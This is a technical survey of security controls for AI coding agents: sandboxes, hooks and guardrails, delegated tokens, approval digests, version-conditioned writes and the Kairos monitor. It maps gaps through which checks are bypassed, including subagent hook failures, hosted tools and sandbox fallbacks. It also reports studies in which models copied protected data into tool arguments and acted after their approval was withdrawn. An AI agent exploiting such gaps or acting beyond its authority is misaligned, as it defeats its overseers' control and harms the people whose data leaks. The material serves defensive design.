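The sandboxes that vendors supply with coding agents mostly use fixed limits. On macOS they rely on Seatbelt, the system's built-in framework for restricting programs. On Linux they use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with a limited view of the file system and, if required, no direct network connection. Child processes inherit the limits, so the test program and everything it starts stay inside the sandbox.

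| | Claude Code | Codex, on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Linux mechanism | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working directory and a temporary directory | The workspace, which includes temporary directories |
| Network | Through a proxy, to approved hosts | Off until the user enables it |

These details come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The Linux mechanisms have changed quickly. In November 2025, Willison found that Codex used Landlock to control file access and seccomp to block the network (*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*).

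With Claude Code's sandbox on and its other settings unchanged, the malicious test could still read the credential file, because commands can read almost every file on the computer. It could not freely send the contents to a new host, since the proxy would hold the connection for a decision. Users can add the file to a list of files that commands may not read, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a similar setting for Codex.

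Removing a secret from the agent's environment works better than guarding it there. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex deletes configured secrets before the agent starts. On Linux, Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of the real credential, so a test that reads the placeholder can't steal the credential. The proxy swaps in the real credential only in requests to approved hosts.

Some actions can also run outside the sandboxes. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. If a program the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. It may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, in some settings without asking anyone. Administrators can turn off both of these fallbacks. To put the other tools behind the same boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole agent in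 a container or a similar enclosure.

Network rules also have a gap between check and use. Codex's proxy looks up a host name and blocks it if it resolves to a private address, but the name may resolve to a different address when the connection opens. OpenAI calls the check best-effort and says a complete fix would have to reuse the address from the first lookup for the connection. Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the host name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to reach a different host by supplying an approved name.

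Other designs divide the work between fixed rules and a supervisor. *Sandlock* (2026) uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce all fixed rules, and sends only decisions that depend on conditions at the time of the call to a separate process. Nvidia's OpenShell, as *Airlock* (2026) describes it, uses Landlock to restrict access to file paths and seccomp to pass every socket call to a supervisor in another container. An outer barrier blocks every network route except the one to the supervisor, even for a call that escaped the seccomp filter.

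### Following data through the kernel

A fixed list of paths cannot express a rule such as "tests may read this file, but whatever has read it may not use the network". Two research systems from 2026 enforce such rules with eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and attach some of them to LSM hooks.

In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes allow, deny or `no_egress` for each file on a list, and a person makes the final choice. The launcher holds the task's first process until the kernel has the complete policy, because a process that started earlier could act before the policy applied. After a process reads a `no_egress` file, it is no longer allowed to send data out. The restriction spreads to its child processes, to files it writes and to programs that read those files.

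ContractWarden checks each attempt to send data as well as each new connection, because a program could otherwise open a connection, read the credentials and then send them over it. The monitor passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests that Cui and colleagues designed. But a harmless program that reads a marked file also loses network access for the rest of the task, and unmarked files have no protection.

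ActPlane, the system by Zheng and colleagues, lets the agent write further rules, because the agent knows which command runs a project's tests. These rules can only add to the ones that a higher authority loaded before the agent started. Agents complied after 98 per cent of detected violations when they received the reason for the refusal, compared with 31 per cent when they received only a generic error.

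ActPlane lengthened a replay of agent work by 1.9 per cent and a build of the Linux kernel by at most 8.4 per cent. In tests that do little except open and read files, Cui and colleagues measured overheads of 36 to 62 per cent for ContractWarden on a physical machine and 137 to 179 per cent for ActPlane. An agent spends much of its time waiting for its model, so the replay and build figures are closer to what a user would notice.

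### What the operating system cannot judge

The kernel handles requests to open a file or make a connection. According to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for agent security, a kernel check can't distinguish sending an e-mail from querying a database and has no information about what the user requested. The specification therefore treats kernel checks as a backstop for checks that have this context. Rules must also be translated into system calls. *ClawLess* (2026), which intercepts agents' system calls with BPF programs, needs a table that maps its permissions to system calls, and the same call can require different permissions depending on its arguments.

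In Zheng and colleagues' study of instruction files from 64 projects, the operating system could enforce only about 45 per cent of the 1,361 rules by observing programs, files and connections. Another 38 per cent depended on what a file contained, and 17 per cent concerned things like the agent's reasoning or style.

Whether to allow an action can also depend on the user's task. Adding a line to a shell's start-up file is reasonable if the user wants a new directory on the command path, but suspicious if the user wants a manual corrected. AgentBouncer therefore gives its arbiter the task, but not the text that a program is about to write. Five of 20 attacks on the start-up file succeeded.

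The `publish_file` operation happens on another machine, so the local kernel handles an encrypted message to the document store whether the agent publishes a public price list or the forecast. Even a proxy that decrypts the message has only the same two names as the harness. OpenAI's sandbox has the same limit, so Codex can request approval for calls to connected services that advertise side effects. These requests again rely on the tool's own description.

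### Where the two layers leave gaps

| Case | Check on the tool call | Check in the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| A test reads the credential file | Misses it | Stops it, if a rule covers the file |
| The agent publishes the forecast to outsiders | The tool server can stop it | Misses it |
| A script sends private source code to an approved host | Usually misses it | Misses it, unless it tracks where the data came from |
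| The agent saves harmful code that another system runs later | May take it for an ordinary edit | May take it for an ordinary write |

The first two cases strongly support using both layers, because each layer stops something the other cannot detect. The third case remains a problem even with both layers. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can allow data leaks, but a coding agent often needs that domain. The company using the agent can approve fewer hosts or mark the source code `no_egress`, but marking the code would also stop the agent from uploading its own finished work.

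Connecting the layers helps only if the information passed between them is current. AgentSentinel's model receives details of the tool call with each system event, but 29 of its 36 false alarms without an attack came mostly from judging an event against an outdated tool call. AgentBouncer reduces this risk by having the harness report when each tool starts and ends, and by holding every system call until it has decided whether to allow it.

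If a script uses the stolen credentials to write to the document store through an approved connection, the harness receives only a command to run tests, and the kernel detects only permitted traffic. The store's own check is the last one left, so the company still needs its rule in `place_file()`.

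## Tool calls that skip the agent's main loop

In an agent's main loop, the model requests a tool, the harness runs its hooks, and then the tool runs. Other code can also start a tool, just as the nightly job in the document store calls `place_file()` without any outside request. An agent has at least six such routes:

- A subagent, which the first agent starts for part of a task, calls the tool in a loop of its own.
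- The model writes a program, and the program calls tools from a sandbox.
- One tool calls another.
- A scheduled job starts the agent when no user is present.
- Another program sends a request straight to the tool server's network address.
- The model's provider runs the tool on its own servers.

Suppose the company adds a tool called `export_report(report, format)`. It turns a report into a PDF, then puts the PDF in the Sales folder by calling the function behind `publish_file` from within the tool server. The gateway has a rule for `publish_file`, but it receives only `export_report("forecast", "pdf")`, which looks like a harmless conversion. The inner call never leaves the server, so the gateway can't check it.

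### Subagents

According to Anthropic, a subagent's tool calls trigger hooks in Claude Code, and the hook receives the subagent's identifier and type. However, Thinking Through Code's *Your Claude Code Hooks Don't Protect Your Subagents* reports that one user's subagents ran shell commands and wrote files without triggering any hooks. This is a single account, and the cause may have been an older version or that user's configuration. A company can test its own installation by having a subagent attempt a harmless call that the hook should refuse.

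GitHub treated it as a defect when hooks didn't run on subagents' tool calls in Copilot, its coding agent. According to *Subagent Tool Dispatch*, a proposed design, Copilot creates a child session with its own identifier for each custom subagent, but the hooks belong to the parent session. *Fix onPreToolUse and permission hooks not firing for sub-agent tool calls* (2026), dated 21 April, adds a fallback for requests from sessions that the Java library doesn't recognise. GitHub (2026) lists the fix for the command-line version in release 1.0.49, dated 18 May.

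Developers who build their own agents on Copilot may still have this gap. *Fix sub-agent hook propagation* (SteveSandersonMS, 2026) proposed a change on 14 May that covers five programming languages and gives each hook the identifier of the session that made the call. The change was still an open proposal in mid-May. It depends on a newer way of running subagents that developers have to switch on, and the older way doesn't support these hooks for subagents. The flags that restrict an agent's tools, a simpler control, also didn't apply to Copilot's subagents until a release of 27 January 2026, according to GitHub.

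Crush, a coding agent from the company Charm, deliberately doesn't run hooks on subagents' tool calls. Charm says that a single delegated turn would otherwise trigger the same hook many times. In Charm's undated source file *hooked_tool.go*, the harness wraps each of the main agent's tools in code that runs the hooks first, and gives subagents the unwrapped tools. A hook still runs on the call that starts the subagent. A company using Crush can therefore use hooks to block delegation altogether, but it can't use them to allow delegation while blocking the subagent's calls to `publish_file`.

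A check on the call that starts a subagent also works only if the harness enforces the decision. In Cursor, a code editor with an agent, a hook's refusal to start a subagent had no effect, cy_c reported in *`subagentStart` Hook Deny Is Not Enforced*. A reply confirmed the bug and suggested using a different hook in the meantime. *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool* describes a related fault in Cursor 2.4.37, where the harness used a subagent's original instructions even though a hook had rewritten them. According to GitHub, Copilot's hook for starting a subagent can add text to the subagent's instructions but can't block it from starting.

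According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guardrail on the user's input in the Agents SDK runs only for the first agent in a workflow, and one on the final output runs only for the last. A tool guardrail runs whichever agent calls the tool. However, a developer can turn an agent into a tool for another agent, and OpenAI notes that the function for doing this has no option for tool guardrails. So the developer could put a guardrail on `publish_file`, but not directly on a reporting agent used as a tool.

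### Tools and programs that call tools

A check that depends on a tool's name misses any other tool that performs the same operation. Claude Code can start shell commands through its Bash tool or its Monitor tool. Since version 2.1.314, a hook for Bash also runs on Monitor's shell commands. The hook can refuse those commands but can't approve or rewrite them. In earlier versions, a company that wanted to check every shell command had to know about both tools. Likewise, the gateway's administrators can't rely on the name `export_report` and have to know what the tool does inside the server.

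A hook can start a tool call that the model never requested. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that sends the path of an edited file to a scanning tool on an MCP server. The model chose that path, so text from the model reaches a second tool without a second request. The company should include its hooks among the internal callers when it lists the routes to a tool.

Some checks wrap the function that runs a tool, and others are in a list that the harness runs. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* describes one of each for OpenAI's SDK. The JavaScript version wraps the tool's function, and the Python version adds a guardrail. A wrapper also covers code that calls the wrapped function directly, without the SDK's usual steps. But `export_report` calls an ordinary function underneath the `publish_file` tool, so a wrapper around `publish_file` would miss that call too.

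Whether the harness can check tool calls from a program that the model writes depends on how the program reaches the tools. If the program sends each request back to the harness, the harness can run the same hook as for any other call. If the sandbox holds a credential for the tool server, the program can contact the server itself, and the harness handles only the command that started the program. The company can prevent this by keeping the credential out of the sandbox and blocking the sandbox's connection to the server. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, likewise applies network limits to child processes and to any other environment that the agent delegates work to.

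A direct request to the tool server bypasses Claude Code's hooks and the Agents SDK's guardrails because both run in the harness, so no update to the harness can fix this. MCP's authorization rules for web connections let the server require a valid token, but Silverlock points out that they do not define a policy for individual tools or arguments. The tool server has to either refuse connections that don't come from the gateway or apply the policy itself.

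### Scheduled jobs and hosted tools

Copilot's command-line version has had experimental commands for scheduling prompts since 2 June 2026. Scripts can also start it in a non-interactive mode. From 1 May, this mode ignored hooks stored in the project's repository unless the user set an environment variable. GitHub called this the secure default, presumably because a hook is a program and an unfamiliar repository could contain a harmful one. Since 18 May, the mode loads these hooks if the user has marked the folder as trusted. A nightly job that works in a new copy of the repository may therefore run without the hooks.

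The cloud version of Copilot grants all tool permissions in advance because no user is there to approve them. GitHub says that hooks for permission requests therefore have no effect, but hooks before tool calls still run. If one of these returns "ask", the harness refuses the call. By default, the cloud version runs only the hooks in the repository, not those in a programmer's personal settings. Claude Code's cloud sessions don't read the user's local settings file either. A check that runs on the programmer's laptop may therefore not run for the same task in the cloud.

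Google's Antigravity differs between products in a similar way. In *Do Antigravity IDE / 2.0 actually execute plugin hooks*, a user reports a controlled test in which hooks ran in the command-line tool but not in the editor (a build from 17 June 2026) or the desktop app.

A broken hook is more serious in a scheduled job, because nobody is watching for the warning. Crush logs a warning and goes ahead with the tool call. Copilot's command-line version also used to let the call through, but has refused it since 1 June, according to GitHub's changelog. However, GitHub's undated hooks reference still describes such failures as skipped.

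OpenAI's *Tools* explains that hosted tools run next to the model on the provider's computers. The SDK's tool guardrails don't cover these tools. Arcjet, which sells a competing check, notes that OpenAI's guide also excludes hosted MCP tools from guardrails. Tools that the developer's program loads from a local MCP server can have guardrails. A guardrail can therefore cover `publish_file` only if the company's program, rather than OpenAI, connects to the tool server. If OpenAI connects, the company has to give OpenAI the gateway's address and block direct connections to the server.

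Microsoft's Foundry service can check hosted tool calls on the provider's side, but only for tools that support it. Microsoft lists eight, including its SharePoint and Bing tools. Its example control checks for hostile instructions in a tool's response, rather than who can read the Sales folder. In Cursor, the hook before tool calls doesn't run for the built-in web search, according to a reply in *Unstable Cursor Hooks*.

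### Whose permission counts

When one agent asks another to act, the access check has to use the right subject. Suppose agent A, the employee's assistant, asks agent B, a publishing agent, to put the forecast in the Sales folder. B is allowed to write to every shared folder.

If the store checks only B's permissions, an employee who isn't allowed to write to the Sales folder can publish there through her assistant, and B becomes a confused deputy. Checking only A's permissions has a similar problem, because A serves many employees and needs enough rights for all of them. If the store checks only the employee's permissions, injected text in either agent's input can cause any action she is allowed to take, although the task needs just one file and one folder.

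The safest general rule is to require permission from all of them. Let *U* be the set of operations that the employee may perform, *T* those that the task needs, and *A* and *B* those that each agent may perform. The permitted operations are then:

E = U ∩ T ∩ A ∩ B

Each additional agent adds another set to the intersection, so delegation can reduce the permitted operations but never add to them. Silverlock's design works this way. A person approves a template for each kind of task. The system intersects the template with the rights of the agent service and of whoever started the task, then applies the resource owner's rules. For a nightly job, the template can rely on someone's standing authority, so nobody has to be present.

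The rule is too strict for an agent meant to do something its users aren't allowed to do themselves. For instance, a payroll agent might read everyone's salary and return only the average. The company would have to check the employee's right to request the average and the agent's right to read the salaries, much as SELinux checks two subjects against two files on overlayfs.

### Passing on identity, narrowing credentials and binding tokens

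Existing standards for web authorization supply much of what the store needs to apply such a rule. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, from 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. DPoP, from 2023, binds a token to a secret key. In the example, the two could work together as follows:

1. The harness of agent A holds a token for the employee's task.
2. When A delegates the publication, the company's authorization server exchanges this token for a new one. The new token names the employee as the person represented, B as the current actor and A as an earlier actor.
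3. The server limits the new token to publishing the forecast in the Sales folder within the next ten minutes, and binds it to a key held by B's harness.
4. B's harness sends the token with the tool call, together with proof that it has the key. The model never receives the key.
5. The tool server exchanges the token again for one that the document store accepts, and the store checks the employee's rights as well as the company's rule.

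The token exchange standard permits the narrowing in step 3 but doesn't guarantee it, because the authorization server's policy determines what the new token allows. The list of earlier actors is there to show who took part. The server therefore has to apply A's limits when it issues B's token.

Binding also leaves a gap, because the proof covers the request's method and address but not its body or the tool's arguments. For example, `publish_file` takes the file and the folder as arguments, so if faulty code in the harness changed the folder after the check, the proof would still be valid. Silverlock therefore requires the harness to finalize the whole request before the check and send it unchanged afterwards.

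| Problem | Passing on the employee's identity | Narrowing the credential | Binding the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee may not write to the Sales folder, but B may | Stops it | Stops it, if the server considered her rights | No effect |
| Injected text requests that B publish a price list to partners | No effect, if she may publish it | Stops it | No effect |
| Someone copies the token from a log | No effect | Limits the thief to one file, one folder and ten minutes | Stops it, unless the thief also has the key |
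| A partner gains access to the Sales folder before the write | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Narrowing the token also helps make up for the fact that the tool server doesn't receive the conversation. A token that covers only the forecast can't be used to publish the price list, no matter who asked for the publication. But somebody has to define the task before the agent reads any untrusted text, which is difficult when the employee doesn't yet know which files she needs.

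Any restriction that the task acquires while running must also apply to its subagents. Otherwise, if A loses access to outside services after reading the forecast, it could pass the contents to B, which still has access. Silverlock's design removes the access for the whole task and holds back the sensitive data until every component that enforces the policy has confirmed the change. His article describes an architecture and reports no measurements of how often such restrictions would interrupt legitimate work.

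None of this settles what an agent should do when it serves several people at once. Suppose an agent in a team's chat channel summarises a file that only one member may read, and another member then asks about the summary. The agent can either leak the file or limit itself to what everyone may see, which makes it less useful. Reusing a stored answer causes the same leak. Silverlock expresses doubt that anyone can build a complete solution today.

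### Whether to check inner calls again

Charm and GitHub took opposite views of the same behaviour, and both have reasons. If a subagent makes 40 tool calls and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one, the approvals take almost seven minutes. People also stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. Silverlock gives the example of Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users clicked without reading. Repeated prompts can also be bugs. Before version 1.0.62 (13 June 2026), approving a tool call in Copilot could produce a second prompt for the same call.

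A refusal halfway through a task can also break the task. `export_report` may have spent a minute creating the PDF before the inner call fails, and in a scheduled job nobody is there to grant an exception. GitHub lets developers who use its Copilot library exempt a trusted tool from permission prompts if their application already limits the tool's inputs.

Whoever approves the outer call can't tell from it what the inner calls will do. A subagent told to "prepare the quarterly report" may write a harmless draft or publish the report. If the harness checks only the outer call, the main agent can use every tool its subagent has, and anyone allowed to export a report with `export_report` can also publish it.

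Most of the objections are to prompting a person, but the danger comes from omitting the access check. If each check takes ten milliseconds, a program can check all 40 calls in less than half a second. The company can check every inner call automatically and involve a person only when someone defines a new kind of task or when a permitted action carries a high risk. Charm's objection still applies to hooks that do more than check, such as one that sends a notification at each call. That hook can skip notifications for subagents' calls if the harness passes it the caller's identity, as Claude Code does.

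### The placement that covers every route

If `place_file()` checks access inside the document store, the company no longer has to find every route in advance or decide which callers to check. A subagent, a sandboxed program, `export_report`, a nightly job, a direct request and a hosted tool must all call that function to put the forecast in the Sales folder. This works only if the store has no other function that writes to shared folders.

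This approach has several drawbacks. Every tool and agent on the way to the store must pass on the employee's identity in a form the store can verify, and older jobs may have no such identity to pass on. Each back-end also needs its own check, so protecting the document store does not protect the mail system. A back-end refuses a call only after the agent has done most of the work, and programmers have to make tools such as `export_report` clean up after a failure.

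If another firm runs the store, the company may be unable to change it. The next best place for the check is the function in the tool server that both `publish_file` and `export_report` call. The company would have to make sure that only this server holds a credential for writing to the shared folders, because any other program with one could bypass the check.

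## Keeping a permission valid until the tool acts

A check inside `place_file()` runs when the document store writes the file, but other decisions about publishing have to come earlier. The harness determines whether the employee requested the publication, and a manager may have to approve it. These permissions protect the forecast only if they are still valid when the document store writes it to the Sales folder.

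### Why agents have longer gaps

An agent's model has to read the result of one step before it requests the next, and the request then crosses a network. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. Waiting for a person takes longer, and AEGIS allows up to five minutes. A whole task may run for hours or days, according to *CoAgent* (2026), a study of agents working on shared data at the same time. At an average of one relevant change an hour, the earlier formula gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a change within ten seconds and more than 99.9 per cent within eight hours.

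The proposed Linux hooks for bind mounts run under a lock, which closes the gap between the check and the mount, but an agent can't reasonably hold a lock while it waits for a person. A colleague who urgently needed to remove a former partner from the Sales folder would have to wait too. If the harness crashed while holding the lock, the folder would stay locked until someone noticed.

### Tasks that read first and act later

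*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers by the mechanism they study and finds only two about this gap, the earlier from August 2025. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) builds a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that have at least two tool calls, since a gap needs a check and a later use.

They then read the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. They labelled a task vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it had not changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 got this label. It means only that the data could change between the two calls, not that anyone changed it during a run or that a change would do harm.

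Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with an agent based on GPT-4o:

- **Prompt rewriting:** A model rewords the user's request so that it favours a single safe step or a fresh check just before acting. The number of tasks with a vulnerable plan fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable.
- **State monitoring:** GPT-4o labels, in advance, every pair of tools that could form a check and a dependent use. During a run, the monitor halts the agent before it completes such a pair and alerts the user. It detected 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14 per cent of those that the agent planned.
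- **Fused tools:** One combined tool replaces a pair that the monitor has labelled, so the second call no longer waits for the model. In a simulated Slack workspace, the average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12 to 8 per cent. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, the number of flawed runs fell from about eight to five, which could easily be chance. The main text also doesn't explain why only 12 per cent of runs contained a flaw when the agent had made vulnerable plans for 55 of the tasks.

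Each defence left some flaws. The requests in the benchmark are explicit, so rewording them rarely changes which tools the agent needs. The monitor classifies pairs of tools by their descriptions, without the user's request or the agent's plan, and a pair it misses can't be fused. A fused pair still leaves a gap of 0.07 seconds, unless the services behind both tools share a transaction. Fusing also works only if an ordinary program can decide what to do with the first result, because the model no longer reads it before the second call.

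### Web pages that change before the click

An agent that uses a browser can meet the same problem within a single step. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, for example when an advertisement appears over the button the agent is about to click.
- A value changes. The agent may buy a ticket if it costs no more than 600 dollars, but the price rises from 500 to 700 while the model is reasoning.
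- The next step expires, as when a one-time password runs out.

All ten agents failed every test with a changed value or an expired step. Three passed the layout tests because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of clicking at a position on the screen. Selecting by identity is like using a file descriptor instead of a path name. A stable reference fixes which button the agent presses, but the price beside the button can still change.

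The researchers added a monitor to one of the agents. It records changes to the page while the model is reasoning, checks them just before the click, and cancels the action if any are relevant. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the monitor, but did not fail in ten runs of each case with it. A warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The monitor shortened the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

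A monitor that cancelled after any change at all would have had the same score, because the page changed in every case. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can cause needless interruptions, but they did not measure how often this happens. The monitor also checks only the page, so it misses a price that has changed in the shop's database but not yet on the screen.

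No current browser can combine the check and the click into one indivisible step. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a precondition and carry it out only if the precondition still holds. Many databases and web services already support such conditional writes.

### Tying an approval to the exact call

An approval can fail even if nothing changes while the agent waits. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent then did. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

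A digest can prevent mismatches between the approved call and the executed one. It is a short value computed from data of any length. With the standard method SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same digest. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, describe a monitor that ties a person's confirmation to the SHA-256 digest of the complete call. For `publish_file`, this could work as follows:

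1. The harness writes out the call in a fixed format, with the server, the tool and every argument. Without a fixed format, the same arguments in a different order would give a different digest.
2. It shows the manager this text and stores its digest with the approval.
3. Just before sending the call, the harness computes the digest again. If the folder is now "Partners" instead of "Sales", the digests differ and the approval no longer applies.

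The manager has to see the whole call, since the arguments may contain something that the tool's name doesn't reveal. Dong and colleagues, who mainly studied this problem, gave five models invented customer profiles and a memo claiming, with varying degrees of pressure, that a tool needed the private details. The models copied at least one protected detail into the arguments in 60 of 120 sessions. In 90 sessions the instructions restricted the use of such data, and the models still copied it in 40 of them. The researchers tested their monitor on a few prepared examples to see whether it could block such calls, but they did not test the confirmation step.

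A digest of the arguments doesn't show whether anything else has changed since the approval. The call is `publish_file("forecast", "Sales")` at both 14:00 and 14:05, so the digest is the same, even though a colleague gave a partner access to the folder at 14:03. Even if the call used permanent identifiers instead of names and the approval included a digest of the forecast's text, the approval would not cover who can read the folder.

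### Making the write conditional

The document store can connect the call to the state of the world by giving each object a version number that increases with every change. A client that has read version 31 can then request a write that happens only if the object is still at version 31. The store compares the numbers and writes in one indivisible step. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists existing forms of this method in the web protocol HTTP, the container manager Kubernetes and Amazon's DynamoDB database.

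Suppose the forecast's label is at version 4 and the Sales folder's reader list is at version 31 when the gateway checks the call at 14:00. The harness includes both numbers in the call, so the manager's approval and its digest cover them too. When the colleague adds the partner, the reader list moves to version 32. At 14:05 the store refuses the write because the call lists version 31 and the reader list is now at version 32.

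The condition has to cover every fact the decision relied on. `publish_file` changes the folder's contents, while the colleague changes its reader list. If the store compared only the version of the contents, both operations would succeed and the partner could read the forecast, a problem database researchers call write skew.

Problems also arise between agents when version checks skip facts that an agent only reads. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a test in which one agent reported a problem in a ticket, a second agent read the ticket and handed the case on, and the first agent then changed the ticket. The system compared versions only for write operations, so no check failed and the second agent passed on outdated information.

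Version numbers also cause refusals that nobody needs. If the colleague adds a new employee instead of a partner, the reader list moves to version 32 just the same. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compares three conditions that a system could test before a write:

- Nothing in the whole system has changed since the agent planned the action.
- None of the facts that the agent read has changed.
- The actual requirement still holds, in this case that no outsider can read the folder.

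The last condition allows the write after a new employee joins and refuses it after a partner joins. But someone has to express the requirement as a test that a program can run, whereas a program can compare version numbers whatever they stand for.

A refusal is more useful if it includes what has changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, which applies version conditions to files that several agents edit. When STORM refuses a write, it returns the file's current content, the differences since the agent last read it and a list of other outdated files. The agent can then revise its plan without rereading everything. Similarly, the document store could report that the reader list has moved from 31 to 32, and the harness could request a new approval.

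### Leases and single-use reservations

A lease is a lock or a permission that expires by itself. When the manager approves the call at 14:05:00, the harness could take a ten-second lease on the reader list from the store and read the list again. If the list were still at version 31, the store would write the forecast, and a colleague who wanted to add a reader would wait ten seconds at most. In the example the list is at version 32, so the harness would release the lease and request a new approval. The store must refuse a write that arrives after 14:05:10, because the list may have changed by then.

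When STORM refuses an agent's write, it gives that agent a short lease that reserves the file. Without the lease, two agents could keep making each other's work outdated.

A lease can also apply to the permission itself. If the manager withdraws the approval at 14:04 but nobody has changed the forecast or the folder, a write that depends only on their version numbers would still succeed. If approvals and documents are in separate systems, the store can't check both in one transaction of its own. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service therefore issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact call. The store uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. Withdrawing the approval before the service issues the reservation prevents the write. A later withdrawal may fail to stop it, but only until the reservation expires.

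All the conditions must also belong to the same approval. Suppose one manager approves the publication when the reader list is at version 31. The list moves to version 32, and a second manager approves that version but then withdraws the approval. A program that checks separately for a live approval and a current version number finds both, although no live approval covers version 32. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. He proved with a computer-checked model that requiring one complete approval prevents it, provided the services involved keep honest records.

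In one of his experiments, coding agents fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code after their approval had been withdrawn without notice. With a version check alone, all 12 attempts to publish to the live system succeeded. The full check stopped all 12, and in 11 cases the agent published to a test environment instead, which its instructions allowed. The full check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. In a separate test, five models had the authorization rule in their instructions. When they weren't told about a change, they mostly went ahead without authority, even if they had a tool that could have revealed the change.

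### Checking and acting in one tool

The store can also offer a tool that applies the rule in the same transaction as the write, as `place_file()` does. The harness then doesn't need to send version numbers, and a new employee joining the readers doesn't cause a refusal.

Such a tool can apply only the rules that its programmers wrote. The manager may have approved the publication because only eight people could read the folder, and might have refused if 200 other employees could read it too, even though the company's rule allows either audience. The store therefore needs the transaction to apply the rule, and a version number to check that any facts a person has judged haven't changed.

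The table shows whether each method, used alone, would stop the write after four different changes.

| Change before the write | Digest of the call | Versions of the label and reader list | Rule in the store's transaction | Single-use reservation for the exact call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code replaces "Sales" with another staff folder | Yes | Yes, if the versions belong to a named folder | No | Yes |
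| A colleague adds a partner to Sales | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A colleague adds an employee to Sales | No | Yes | No | No |
| The manager withdraws the approval | No | No | No | Yes, if the service has not yet issued the reservation |

### Holding an action until there is more evidence

*Kairos* instead lets the monitor delay an action while the agent continues to work. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and the monitor checks every file change and network request that leaves it. A written policy lists trusted sources and permitted destinations. The monitor releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient, come from a trusted source and the policy allows its data to go to the destination. It refuses any action that a rule forbids and refers the rest to an "oracle", which was a language model in the tests but could be a person. The oracle can't overrule a refusal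 by the policy.

How long an action can wait depends on what the agent needs from it:

- **File changes** go into a copy that only the agent can see, much as Linux prepares new credentials in a private copy.
- **Requests that change something elsewhere** wait at a proxy if the agent only needs to know that they succeeded. In the meantime, the agent receives a stand-in reply.
- **Requests for information**, such as fetching a web page, can't wait, because the agent needs the answer to continue. The oracle has to decide before the request leaves.

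For example, a guide on the web tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many projects have such scripts, so the file change alone doesn't show whether this one is harmful. Kairos holds the change while the agent keeps working. When the agent commits its code, the script runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle can now discard the script too.

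A late refusal requires more work than a refusal before the action. Later steps may have built on the held action, so Kairos discards the whole group of staged files and waiting requests. But it can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's input, so it sends the agent a list of the actions that never took place and an instruction to continue with the rest of the task. Without this notice, the agent might tell the employee that the forecast was in the Sales folder when the proxy had never sent the request.

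The developers compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

When Kairos refused everything that the policy did not clearly allow, about as many attacks succeeded as with the full system, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of the harmless tasks. The policy therefore provided most of the security, while holding actions and consulting the oracle kept the agent useful. Another test used a different benchmark, a smaller model and an attacker who reworded each attack over six rounds. In that test, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded with Kairos and 52.4 per cent without a defence.

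Holding actions had greater drawbacks on open-ended tasks. Kairos reduced the rate of successful attacks on these tasks from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent. Tasks that continued after one held action succeeded at 90 per cent of their usual rate, and those that continued after two or more succeeded at 62 per cent of it. Calls to the oracle increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 18 per cent without an attack and by 34 per cent under attack.

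These benchmarks simulate their tools, so the developers connected Kairos to them through an adapter that passed on each tool's name and arguments. The real monitor would see only files and network requests. In a separate test, the real monitor added about two milliseconds to each file operation, but the developers did not measure how well it stops attacks. They also ran each configuration only once.

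For `publish_file`, Kairos would hold the request at the proxy, which gives the colleague more time to add a partner. The oracle decides based on the agent's task and its actions so far, without a current copy of the reader list, so the document store still has to make its own check when the request arrives.

### Transactions across several tools

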